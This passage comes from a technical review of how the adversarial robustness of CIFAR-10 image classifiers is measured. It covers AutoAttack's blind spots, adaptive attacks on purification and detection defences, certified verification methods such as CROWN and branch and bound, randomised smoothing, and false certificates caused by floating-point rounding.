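These comparisons give a minimum for the attack error but not a maximum, because all the attacks might miss the same images. On the first network in the table, AutoAE broke at least five test images that AutoAttack missed. Liu and colleagues prove that AutoAE reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best success rate that any combination of the candidate attacks could achieve in the same number of steps, on the images and network used to build the list. The theorem does not cover new kinds of attack, and all five candidates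 follow gradients.

There is decent evidence that AutoAttack's error on these networks is small. Attacks with different losses, step rules and starting points agree, and large increases in computation find almost nothing more. But *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review combined with a new testing framework, gives two reasons for caution.

Some attacks follow the gradient of the difference between two logits, f_t − f_y, which is the sum of ∇f_t and −∇f_y. If one term is much larger, the attack mostly follows that term, even if the other would lead to a misclassification. Talluri reports that the Margin Decomposition attack, designed for this problem, beats AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Like AutoAE's 29 records, this count does not measure the size of the improvement.

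The other concerns TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found TRADES can mask gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight on the robustness term. So an evaluator can't assume that gradients are reliable just because a network was trained with a standard method. Talluri's summaries need some care, however, because *AUTO-ART* describes AutoAttack as finding overestimates above 10 points in most cases, whereas Croce and Hein found them in 13 of 49.

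### Defences that clean or adapt at test time

Much larger errors occur when a defence does extra work on each image before classifying it. One popular defence, proposed by Nie and colleagues in 2022, uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. It adds random noise to the input to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise in many small steps, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

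AutoAttack needs a gradient through every denoising step. Computing it exactly takes so much memory that evaluators used approximations, so APGD may step in the wrong direction for the full defence. The noise also changes from run to run, so one trial isn't enough to establish whether an altered image is reliably misclassified.

Talluri reports that the robustness of diffusion purification collapsed once Kassis and colleagues (2025) corrected both problems. A separate testing framework, DiffHammer, confirmed the result. This casts serious doubt on any high AutoAttack score for such a defence, even one from the `rand` version, because averaging 20 gradients doesn't help if all 20 are computed incorrectly.

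The number of trials matters because of simple probability. If an image fools the defence with probability q on each run, an attacker who may submit it n times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each attempt has a q = 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts succeeds at least once 92% of the time. A single-run test would count the same image as robust 95% of the time. Talluri recommends at least 50 runs per image.

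A randomised classifier can misclassify an image without any attack if it is run on that image enough times. Tramèr and colleagues found this in a classifier by Li and colleagues (2019), which bases its decision on randomly sampled codes for each class. Given the same unaltered test image repeatedly, it was wrong 5–10% of the time. Taking a majority vote over many runs removes these errors, because a wrong answer on 5% of runs almost never wins the vote. Voting does not protect against an image that fools the defence on most runs. According to Talluri, the attacks of Kassis and colleagues also defeated purification with majority voting.

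Test-time adaptation defences adjust the input or the network for each image, often by running an optimisation before they classify it. RobustBench excludes those with an optimisation loop, and Croce and colleagues list a standard evaluation for them as future work. If an evaluator treats the adapted network as fixed, the gradient does not account for how the adaptation will respond to the attacker's next change to the image. AutoAttack then attacks a slightly different classifier from the one the defence uses.

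To get around this, evaluators can attack the classifier without the adaptation and test the resulting images on the complete defence, as Croce and Hein did with JEM-10.

### Defences that needed a different attack

Some defences defeat a standard attack because the attack has the wrong objective. Roth and colleagues (2019), for example, tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. AutoAttack stops once an image is misclassified, whether or not a detector would reject it.

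The detector adds random noise δ to an image and checks how much the logits change. If y is the predicted class and i another class, it computes

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[f_i(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{f_y(x)-f_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

and rejects the image if the result exceeds a threshold. The second term is the lead of the predicted class without noise, and the first is minus its average lead with noise. The sum is therefore the lead that the noise destroys. If a clean image has a lead of 10 that falls to 9, the sum is 1. An adversarial image with a lead of 30 that falls to 18 gives 12 and is easy to spot.

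Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks tend to produce images that are unusual in one of two ways. PGD keeps raising the loss after the decision has changed, which gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead. Attacks that minimize the change to the image stop close to the decision boundary, where a little noise can reverse the decision. Both kinds of image give a large sum.

So they looked for images with normal logits. For each image x they picked an unaltered image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

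$$\|f(x')-f(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where x′ is the altered version of x. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Roth and colleagues had claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. It caught only 17% of the new ones, or 10% in a version that combined ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this objective over random noise, the detector caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier. The original evaluation had already averaged over noise but had kept the usual PGD objective, so it continued to produce images with an abnormally large lead.

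Li and colleagues' classifier shows how complexity can hide a weakness. For each class, it runs three networks on ten random codes and combines four scores into one logit. Gradient attacks made little progress against it. Tramèr and colleagues found that a few thousand random perturbations reduced the MNIST version's accuracy to below 50%. They attribute this to the large random variation in the four scores.

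No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The team contacted the designers before publication, and every group acknowledged that the attacks were effective except one, which did not reply. The failures are therefore well established, even though most of the original figures came from the designers' own attacks rather than AutoAttack.

Several of these defences, like thermometer encoding, made adversarial training less effective because they weakened the attack used during training.

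### Are new defences fitted to AutoAttack?

A fixed test encourages researchers to develop methods that pass it, and Croce and colleagues cite this overadaptation as a reason for inviting adaptive attacks. Even if nobody cheats, ranking by score favours networks with a large attack error, because the score is the sum of true robust accuracy and that error. For example, a network with 68% robust accuracy and an error of 4 points scores 72%, and so ranks above one with 70% robust accuracy and an error of 0.1 points, which scores 70.1%.

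The 2022 results show little sign that ordinary adversarially trained networks were overfitted to AutoAttack. Liu and his co-authors built AutoAE on a much weaker network, yet even at the top of the leaderboard its scores differed from AutoAttack's by only a few hundredths of a point. The gaps there would probably be larger if training methods had been exploiting weaknesses specific to AutoAttack, although AutoAE is made from similar components and could share some of those weaknesses.

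The larger gaps occur in networks with unusual components. For Kang and colleagues' 2021 network, AutoAttack accuracy is 7.1 points above the best known figure of 64.20%. That figure exactly matches the best known accuracy of a network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with synthetic images. A likely explanation is that Kang and colleagues added a component to that network and that attack images made for the original also fooled the modified version.

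MeanSparse, the leading entry by AutoAttack accuracy, may be a similar case. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including a rise from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet.

But the operator that replaces internal values with their average when they are within a threshold T of it could also make gradient attacks less effective. Inside the threshold its slope is zero, so the attack gets no gradient through that value, even if a slightly larger change would push it across the threshold, where the output jumps by T. This is milder than k-Winners-Take-All because values outside the threshold still have normal gradients, but the higher score could come partly from the attack missing adversarial examples.

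That would explain the lower figure of 73.10% in RobustBench's model list. The list does not describe the attack, so it is unclear whether anyone designed one for the thresholds. Until someone publishes results from such an attack, 75.28% is poor evidence that MeanSparse is more robust than the original network.

### A sequence of further checks

The first checks below run more of the same attacks, and the later ones require knowledge of the defence. Each can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. An image counts as broken if any attack finds a misclassified version within 8/255, so the results should be combined image by image.

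**More restarts and steps.** If one run finds an adversarial example with probability p, then r independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^r. At p = 10%, 30 runs all miss it only 4% of the time, but at p = 0.1% they all miss it 97% of the time. If the score keeps falling with more restarts, it is certainly too high. If it stays level, that rules out only examples that this attack finds fairly easily. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. Only the images that survived earlier runs need to be run again. Square Attack is the obvious choice for networks that triggered the warning.

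To see whether PGD or APGD has had enough steps, the evaluator can compute the first-order stationarity condition. *AUTO-ART* uses it to look for gradient masking. Ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, it is

$$c(z)=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(z,y)\|_1-\langle z-x,\ \nabla_x L(z,y)\rangle,$$

where x is the original image and z the attack's final one. This is how much further the loss could rise within the ball if it were linear. For example, suppose one value has a gradient of 2 per grey level and the attack has raised it by 5 of the 8 permitted levels. It contributes 8 × 2 − 5 × 2 = 6. A large total suggests that the attack stopped too early or keeps overshooting. A total of zero is reassuring only if the gradient itself is not zero, because a completely masked gradient also gives zero.

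In a **transfer attack from a similar model**, the evaluator makes adversarial images on a version of the network that is easier to attack and tests them on the defended one. For MeanSparse this could be the original network without the operator, and for k-Winners-Take-All a version that keeps more of its values, since its output jumps less. The two networks must be very similar. Retraining the same architecture from a different starting point is usually not enough, because the internal representations can differ widely. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. A transfer attack can therefore refute a claim of 70% robust accuracy, but its failure does little to support a claim of 40%.

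If one layer blocks the gradient, the evaluator can replace it with a differentiable function in the backward pass only, as Athalye and colleagues did to attack thermometer encoding. For a layer that removes noise from its input, the substitute can often be the identity function g(x) = x, because the layer's output is close to its input. The identity is also a natural first substitute to try for MeanSparse, whose operator moves each value by at most T.

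The layer causing the problem may look harmless. One of the thirteen defences passed its outputs through log(exp(v)), which mathematically equals v but makes the computed gradient numerically unstable. Attacks broke the defence once this step was removed. If no smooth substitute for such a layer works, the evaluator can estimate gradients over a wider region, as Tramèr and colleagues did for k-Winners-Take-All.

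**Larger radii.** A ball of radius 16/255 contains the ball of radius 8/255, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack is failing at the larger radius. Accuracy should also approach zero well before the perturbations become extreme. The original attacks on Li and colleagues' classifier did not reduce its accuracy to zero at 25/255 on CIFAR-10, or even at 0.5 on MNIST, which should have warned readers about the evaluation.

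At a radius of 0.5, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%, so an attack that leaves it higher has missed adversarial examples. The same uniform grey image lies within 0.5 of every test image, and a deterministic network assigns it to only one class. Every test image from the other nine classes therefore has a misclassified version, and each class has 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. An attack can pass this check and still fail at 8/255, where adversarial examples are much harder to find.

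For a defence with a new component, the final check is to design an attack for that defence by working out why the earlier attacks failed and writing a loss that avoids the problem. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and adding complexity only when it fails. They also recommend checking that a higher loss means a more successful attack, which was not true of PGD's usual loss against the noise detector.

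Designing an adaptive attack takes time and skill, and researchers have started testing whether AI agents can do it. Talluri reports that Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that one agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real defence implementations, while an agent with a stronger language model succeeded on 54% and 21%, respectively. Newer models may do considerably better. If agents become reliable, adaptive attacks could become a routine part of the evaluation, though an agent's failed attempt would still give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

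## How certified accuracy is computed

A verifier certifies an image by proving that the correct class keeps the largest logit everywhere in the ball. For each wrong class i, it needs the smallest lead that the correct class y can have:

$$m_i=\min_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(f_y(z)-f_i(z)\big).$$

A CIFAR-10 image is robust if the correct class's score stays above each of the other nine classes' scores under every allowed perturbation, which means that the minimum of each of the nine margins is positive. The exact minima are usually too hard to compute, so a verifier first computes a lower bound on each one and certifies the image if all the bounds are positive. If they aren't, an incomplete verifier stops without an answer, while a complete one keeps refining the bounds until it has an answer or runs out of time.

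Bounding the correct logit's lead over a rival directly can give a tighter bound than bounding the two logits separately. Suppose the correct logit ranges from 2 to 6 over the ball and the rival's logit is always exactly 1 lower. The lead is always 1, but the separate ranges, 2 to 6 and 1 to 5, would allow a lead of 2 − 5 = −3. The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so a verifier can subtract the rival's weights from those of the correct class and treat the lead as a single output. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) both state the problem in terms of these differences.

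A very small network is enough to compare the main methods. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units, and an output that stands for the lead of the correct class:

$$f(x)=1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The two ReLU terms add up to the absolute value of x, so the lead is smallest at the two ends of the range. It is still positive there, at 0.5, so the input is robust.

### Interval bound propagation

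The cheapest method gives every unit in the network an interval that its value cannot leave. It starts with the range that the threat model allows for each pixel value and works through the layers in order. If the inputs of a linear layer have interval centres c and half-widths r, its outputs have

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where W holds the weights, b the constants, and |W| is W without its minus signs. For a ReLU layer, the verifier applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. The whole computation costs about as much as two forward passes.

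In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the lead is then 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is negative and so doesn't prove that the prediction is robust. The lead could equal −0.5 only if both ReLU outputs were 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Interval bounds include this impossible case because they are computed for each unit separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same input.

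Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks. But they showed that a suitable loss can train a network for which the bounds are tight, which is why the method is still used even though it is crude.

### Linear relaxation

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which tracks how each unit depends on the network's input. It bounds each ReLU with two straight lines instead of an interval. One line never goes above the function, and the other never goes below it.

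Let l and u be the ends of the interval for the ReLU's input v. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is linear over the whole interval and needs no approximation. Only an unstable unit, with l below 0 and u above it, needs the two lines:

$$\alpha v\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(v)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

In the example, both inputs run from −1 to 1, so the upper lines are

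$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le\frac{x+1}{2},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le\frac{1-x}{2}.$$

The x terms cancel, so the right-hand sides add up to 1. The lead is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is the true minimum, and the proof succeeds.

For a deeper network, CROWN starts from the output and works backwards. Wherever a ReLU enters with a plus sign, a lower bound on the output needs the lower line, and wherever it enters with a minus sign, it needs the upper line. After the last substitution, only a linear function of the pixel values remains, and its minimum over the ball is easy to compute:

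$$f(z)\ \ge\ a\cdot z+c\ \ge\ a\cdot x+c-\varepsilon\,\|a\|_1 .$$

Here ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. The attacker minimizes a linear function by moving each pixel value by the full radius in the direction that lowers the function. The formula ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, which can only lower the bound.

The two lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first needs intervals for all the hidden units. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes an algorithm in which CROWN computes these intervals by running the same backward calculation for each layer in turn. This makes CROWN much slower than interval propagation but gives much tighter bounds.

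Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, but the choice affects how tight the final bound is. For example, a network that outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is never negative. If x ranges from −1 to 1, a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives a lower bound of x, which falls to −1. With equal slopes, x cancels and the bound is 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and it can stop at any time because the bound is valid at every step. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) applies α-CROWN to electricity grids.

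In most networks even the best slopes leave some error. Consider

$$g(x)=0.6+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$$

on the same range. Its true minimum is 0.1, which it reaches at every x from 0 upwards. The input of the second ReLU runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so its upper line is 0.75(x + 1). The first ReLU enters with a plus sign and contributes αx. Together they give

$$g(x)\ \ge\ -0.15+(\alpha-0.75)\,x.$$

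The best slope is 0.75, which leaves a bound of −0.15. No choice of α proves that g stays positive.

### Branch and bound

A complete verifier can settle such a case by splitting it into two branches, one where an unstable ReLU is active (its input is at least 0) and one where it is inactive (its input is at most 0). The ReLU is exactly linear in each branch, so the bounds are tighter in both.

Splitting once on the sign of x is enough to certify f, even with interval bounds. If x lies between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5. The other half is symmetrical. For g, the branch with x ≥ 0 has no unstable units, and g equals 0.1 throughout. In the branch with x ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the upper line of the second becomes 0.5(x + 1), so g is at least 0.1 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.1 because x ≤ 0.

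| Method | Lower bound on f | Lower bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Linear relaxation, best slopes | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In a large network, the verifier keeps splitting any branch that has a negative bound and drops every branch with a positive one. For each branch, it can also run the real network on the input that minimises the relaxed bound. If the network misclassifies that input, it is a counterexample and the search ends. Once the verifier has split every unstable unit in a branch, the bound there is exact, so the search always reaches the right answer given enough time.

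One complication is that the split usually concerns a hidden unit, and the images that make a hidden unit active don't form a box. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) solves this with a multiplier β. In the second branch for g, the bound 0.1 − 0.5x would fall to −0.4 at x = 1 if the verifier minimised it over the full range from −1 to 1. But x is at most 0 inside the branch, so for any β ≥ 0 the term βx is also at most 0 there. Adding it keeps the bound valid for the branch:

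$$g(x)\ \ge\ 0.1+(\beta-0.5)\,x.$$

With β = 0.5, the bound no longer depends on x and equals 0.1 over the full range. β-CROWN uses gradient steps to find good multipliers and slopes for many branches at once on a graphics card. After a split, it updates only the interval of the split unit. This loosens the bounds, but the verifier can process many more branches in the same time, which usually makes up for it.

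The verifier α,β-CROWN (often written alpha-beta-CROWN) combines these methods. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude combinations of unit values no input can produce, and passes some small networks to a mixed-integer solver. It won the 2026 verification competition by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

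SuperSimple, another entrant in the same contest, ran only a PGD attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. This suggests how much branching adds, though the comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and solved tasks in fewer of the benchmarks. The winner's 94% success rate is not a guide to results on CIFAR-10 leaderboards, because many of the contest's tasks involve small networks, such as controllers with five inputs.

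### Why the bounds loosen and the time runs out

A network's depth and width both make the intervals too wide, even when every layer is linear. For example, a layer might turn two numbers (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Applying it twice gives (2a, 2b), so if both inputs lie between −1 and 1, both outputs lie between −2 and 2. Interval propagation doubles the width at each layer and gives −4 to 4, which is twice as wide as the true range. After ten layers, the intervals are 32 times as wide as the true range.

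Similar layers exist for 4, 8, 16 and more numbers. With n numbers, each pair of layers makes the intervals n times too wide, so ten layers of 64 units make them about a billion times too wide. Random weights also make the intervals too wide, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel in the real output but all add to the interval's width.

CROWN handles linear layers exactly, so its error comes from the unstable ReLU units. The upper line is furthest from the function at an input of 0, where the gap is

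$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l}.$$

This gap depends strongly on the radius. If a unit's input interval is centred on 0.5 with a half-width of 0.4, the interval doesn't include 0 and there is no gap. The gap is 0.375 at a half-width of 1 and 0.94 at a half-width of 2. A larger radius therefore makes more units unstable and widens the gap at each one. These gaps widen the intervals in the next layer, which makes more units there unstable.

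Branch and bound can remove the errors, but each unstable unit may double the number of branches. A standard WideResNet-28-10 computes about 2.3 million ReLU outputs for one CIFAR-10 image. Even if only 100 of them were unstable, there would be up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) branches. A good verifier avoids most of these by dropping whole groups of branches early, but only when the bounds are fairly tight.

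Adversarial training doesn't help with this, because it lowers the loss on individual attacked images but does not push the network to keep its intervals narrow. De Palma writes that verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite steady progress in the algorithms and their use of graphics cards. Benchmark designers have had to adapt to this limit. The α,β-CROWN team cut the two CIFAR-10 vision transformers it contributed to the competition down to two and three layers and set the radius at 1/255.

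Networks trained for certification are much easier, but they can still exhaust a verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six such networks, each a seven-layer convolutional design, on 10,000 images per network. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each image. The four CIFAR-10 networks had these timeouts:

| Radius | Network | Images without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 658 (6.58%) |
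| 2/255 | Wider | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 134 (1.34%) |
| 8/255 | Wider | 132 (1.32%) |

At 2/255 the wider network left more than twice as many images undecided. Running the images that timed out one after another would take more than 16 days. Fewer images timed out at 8/255 despite the larger radius, probably because training for that radius has to put much more weight on tight bounds. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size and the radius.

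A complete verifier's certified accuracy depends on the time limit. More time can only turn undecided images into certified or broken ones, so a paper that reports certified accuracy should state the limit and the hardware.

### Networks whose output changes slowly

Some networks need no separate verifier because their design limits how fast the logits can change. If no logit ever changes by more than the largest change to any pixel value, the network is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm. Within a radius ε, the correct logit can then fall by at most ε and a rival can rise by at most ε. The image is certainly robust if

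$$f_y(x)-\max_{i\ne y}f_i(x)>2\varepsilon .$$

A prediction is certified at 8/255 if the top class's score on the unaltered image exceeds the runner-up's by more than 16/255, or about 0.063. One forward pass is enough to check this.

Ordinary linear units can meet the condition only if the absolute values of their weights add up to at most 1. With 3,072 inputs, the average weight is then tiny. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the linear unit with one that measures a distance:

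$$h(x)=\max_i|x_i-w_i|+b.$$

For example, with x = (0.2, 0.7), w = (0.5, 0.6) and b = 0, the two differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so the output is 0.3. If an attacker changes each input by at most 0.03, each difference changes by at most 0.03, and so does the largest of them, which keeps the output between 0.27 and 0.33. The same holds for every unit in the layer, so the next layer also receives changes of at most 0.03. The limit stays at 0.03 through any number of layers, while the intervals in an ordinary network grow.

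These networks are hard to train because the maximum depends on only one input at a time, so its gradient adjusts a single weight per unit. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore started training with a smoother distance that depends on all the inputs, and gradually moved towards the maximum.

SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), generalises the idea. Each unit computes the values |x_i + b_i|, sorts them from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum:

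$$h(x)=\sum_k w_k\,s_k,\qquad \sum_k|w_k|\le 1,$$

where s_k is the k-th largest value. If no input changes by more than ε, the k-th largest value doesn't change by more than ε either, and so neither does the sum. Putting the whole weight on the largest value gives the distance unit again. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also proved that networks made of size-limited linear layers and standard activations cannot represent some functions that a 1-Lipschitz classifier would need, even with only two inputs. Sorting gets around this restriction.

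The one-pass certificate still gives only a lower bound on robust accuracy. A logit may change by less than ε throughout the ball, so an image with a lead below 2ε may be robust.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier, however large, because it uses only the classifier's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. If the correct class wins with probability p above one half, the answer cannot change within an l2 distance of

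$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, R is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image an l2 distance of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74.$$

A certificate for the l-infinity ball therefore needs an l2 radius of at least 1.74. This requirement is very demanding because an l2 ball of that size contains many images that the l-infinity threat model forbids. For example, turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1, for an l2 distance of √3, or 1.73. The certificate would have to cover that change and every other change to a few pixels with the same l2 distance.

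The evaluator can't know p exactly, so they estimate a lower limit from samples. Even if the classifier labels all of 100,000 noisy copies correctly, the evaluator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993. This gives a radius of at most 3.81σ, so reaching 1.74 requires σ of at least 0.46, or about 116 grey levels. Noise this strong hides most of the detail in a small photograph, which makes it difficult to train a classifier that almost always gets the noisy copies right.

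Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each pixel value. It proves that the largest l-infinity radius these distributions can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so another distribution in this class could improve the radius only by a constant factor.

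*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify L-infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that any noise that certifies a radius ε must have a variance that grows in proportion to dε² for nearly all pixel values. This result and the previous one concern certificates that treat the classifier as a black box. A method that also used the classifier's internal structure could in principle do better.

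Unlike a verifier's proof, the guarantee is statistical and doesn't cover a single run of the underlying network. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, often 0.1%, and applies only to the smoothed classifier, which votes over many noisy copies of the input. A smoothing certificate and an AutoAttack score for the underlying network therefore bound different quantities.

Conversely, an l2 certificate of radius R covers an l-infinity radius of R/√3072. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses this formula to compare verifiers for the two norms. A CIFAR-10 certificate at l2 radius 0.141 covers l-infinity changes of up to 0.00254, about two thirds of a grey level.

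### Rounding errors

All of these methods except smoothing prove a statement about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round, so the order of operations can affect the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives simple examples. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, while in double precision it equals 1. Graphics cards can add numbers in a different order from run to run, so the same program on the same machine may not always give the same logits.

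A proof can therefore be correct and yet fail for the program that people run. Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks within l-infinity balls and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, in three steps:

1. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just certify it. Reducing the brightness factor by a further 10⁻⁷ would have made the proof fail.
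2. They had the verifier find the image in the ball where the correct class had almost its smallest lead.
3. They changed that image by random amounts of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per value and kept any change that reduced the lead in the real program, until rounding errors tipped the decision.

The search found a misclassified image inside a ball that the verifier had certified as safe. Rounding errors depend on how a convolution is computed, so Jia and Rinard ran the search separately for each of several PyTorch implementations. They also made CROWN give a wrong result, but only by altering the network's weights or architecture, because CROWN's bounds are usually somewhat loose.

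Szász and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that depends on how the arithmetic is carried out. Part of each network detects the order or precision of the calculations and changes the classifications only in the chosen computing environment. The harmful behaviour doesn't occur when the network is computed with exact real numbers, so checking it with perfect precision doesn't reveal it. All the verifiers they tested accepted such networks.

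Murray asked whether a more conservative method might be safe. The certifier under attack, by Tobler and colleagues, works with l2 distances. It multiplies the limits on how much each layer can stretch a change to get a constant L, and certifies an image if the top class's lead exceeds Lε. L overstates the network's real sensitivity, so the slack might absorb any rounding error.

Murray found false certificates on three ordinary networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a PGD search through all the certified test images found none.

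Murray then produced false certificates by altering the weights. Adding a million to every unit of the last hidden layer, and subtracting the effect in the output layer, barely changes what the network computes in real arithmetic. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases the small differences between images. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% clean accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images at the usual radius, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and at least 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates issued.

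Murray's remedy is to subtract two further terms from the lead before certifying:

$$\hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-(E_{\mathrm{centre}}+E_{\mathrm{ball}})>0.$$

Here m̂(x) is the lead that the program computes. The first E bounds the rounding error on the image itself, and the second bounds it on every image in the ball. The corrected certifier rejected all the known false certificates. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind the certifier, but not the program.

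The correction only slightly reduced certified accuracy, the share of images both certified and correctly classified, on five of the six networks tested. On the sixth, a CIFAR-10 network evaluated at an l2 radius of 0.141, it reduced certified accuracy from 36.0% to 17.0%, and using measurements from a double-precision run raised it to 27.5%. The correction did not reduce certified accuracy for a network that runs entirely in double precision.

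According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and most other leading verifiers assume real arithmetic, without rounding, for both the network and their own calculations. Rounding is unlikely to matter much for an ordinary test image and an honestly trained network, because it can only affect an image that passes by a tiny margin. A complete verifier is more vulnerable to rounding errors than the verifier Murray targeted, because its bounds are tighter. Requiring a margin slightly above zero would remove many borderline cases, but Jia and Rinard warn that such adjustments give no guarantee. Anyone who certifies a network from an untrusted source needs a method that accounts for rounding.

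Rounding also complicates comparing verifiers with attacks. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample for the same image could both count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required the altered image to lie exactly within the ball, then ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the misclassification depended on a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in the outputs, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

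Programming errors are also a risk. The competition included 100 logic puzzles converted into ReLU networks, whose answers the organisers knew in advance, and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample in the main track. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Running AutoAttack on the certified images as well is a safeguard that takes little compute. If it finds an adversarial example for one of them, the evaluator should repeat the forward pass in double precision, which can show whether rounding or a bug is the more likely cause.

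## AutoAttack and certified accuracy on the same models

The highest AutoAttack accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, while the highest certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison of training methods is 40.39%. The first score comes from a large, adversarially trained WideResNet with the MeanSparse operator, and the second from SortNet, a Lipschitz network designed for certification. Because these are different networks, neither score bounds the other network's robust accuracy, and the 35-point difference does not measure uncertainty about how robust either one is.

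The gap between a network's AutoAttack accuracy and its certified accuracy depends mainly on how the network was trained. It is about 1 percentage point for networks trained for certification at 8/255 and about 40 points for adversarially trained ones.

### How certified training works

Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the training loss. The cross-entropy depends only on the leads m_i of the correct class y over each wrong class i:

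$$L(m)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

The loss falls as any lead grows. An attack finds one bad point in the ball, and the loss there can't exceed the worst case. Interval bounds give leads that no point in the ball can fall below, so the loss computed from them can't be lower than the worst case:

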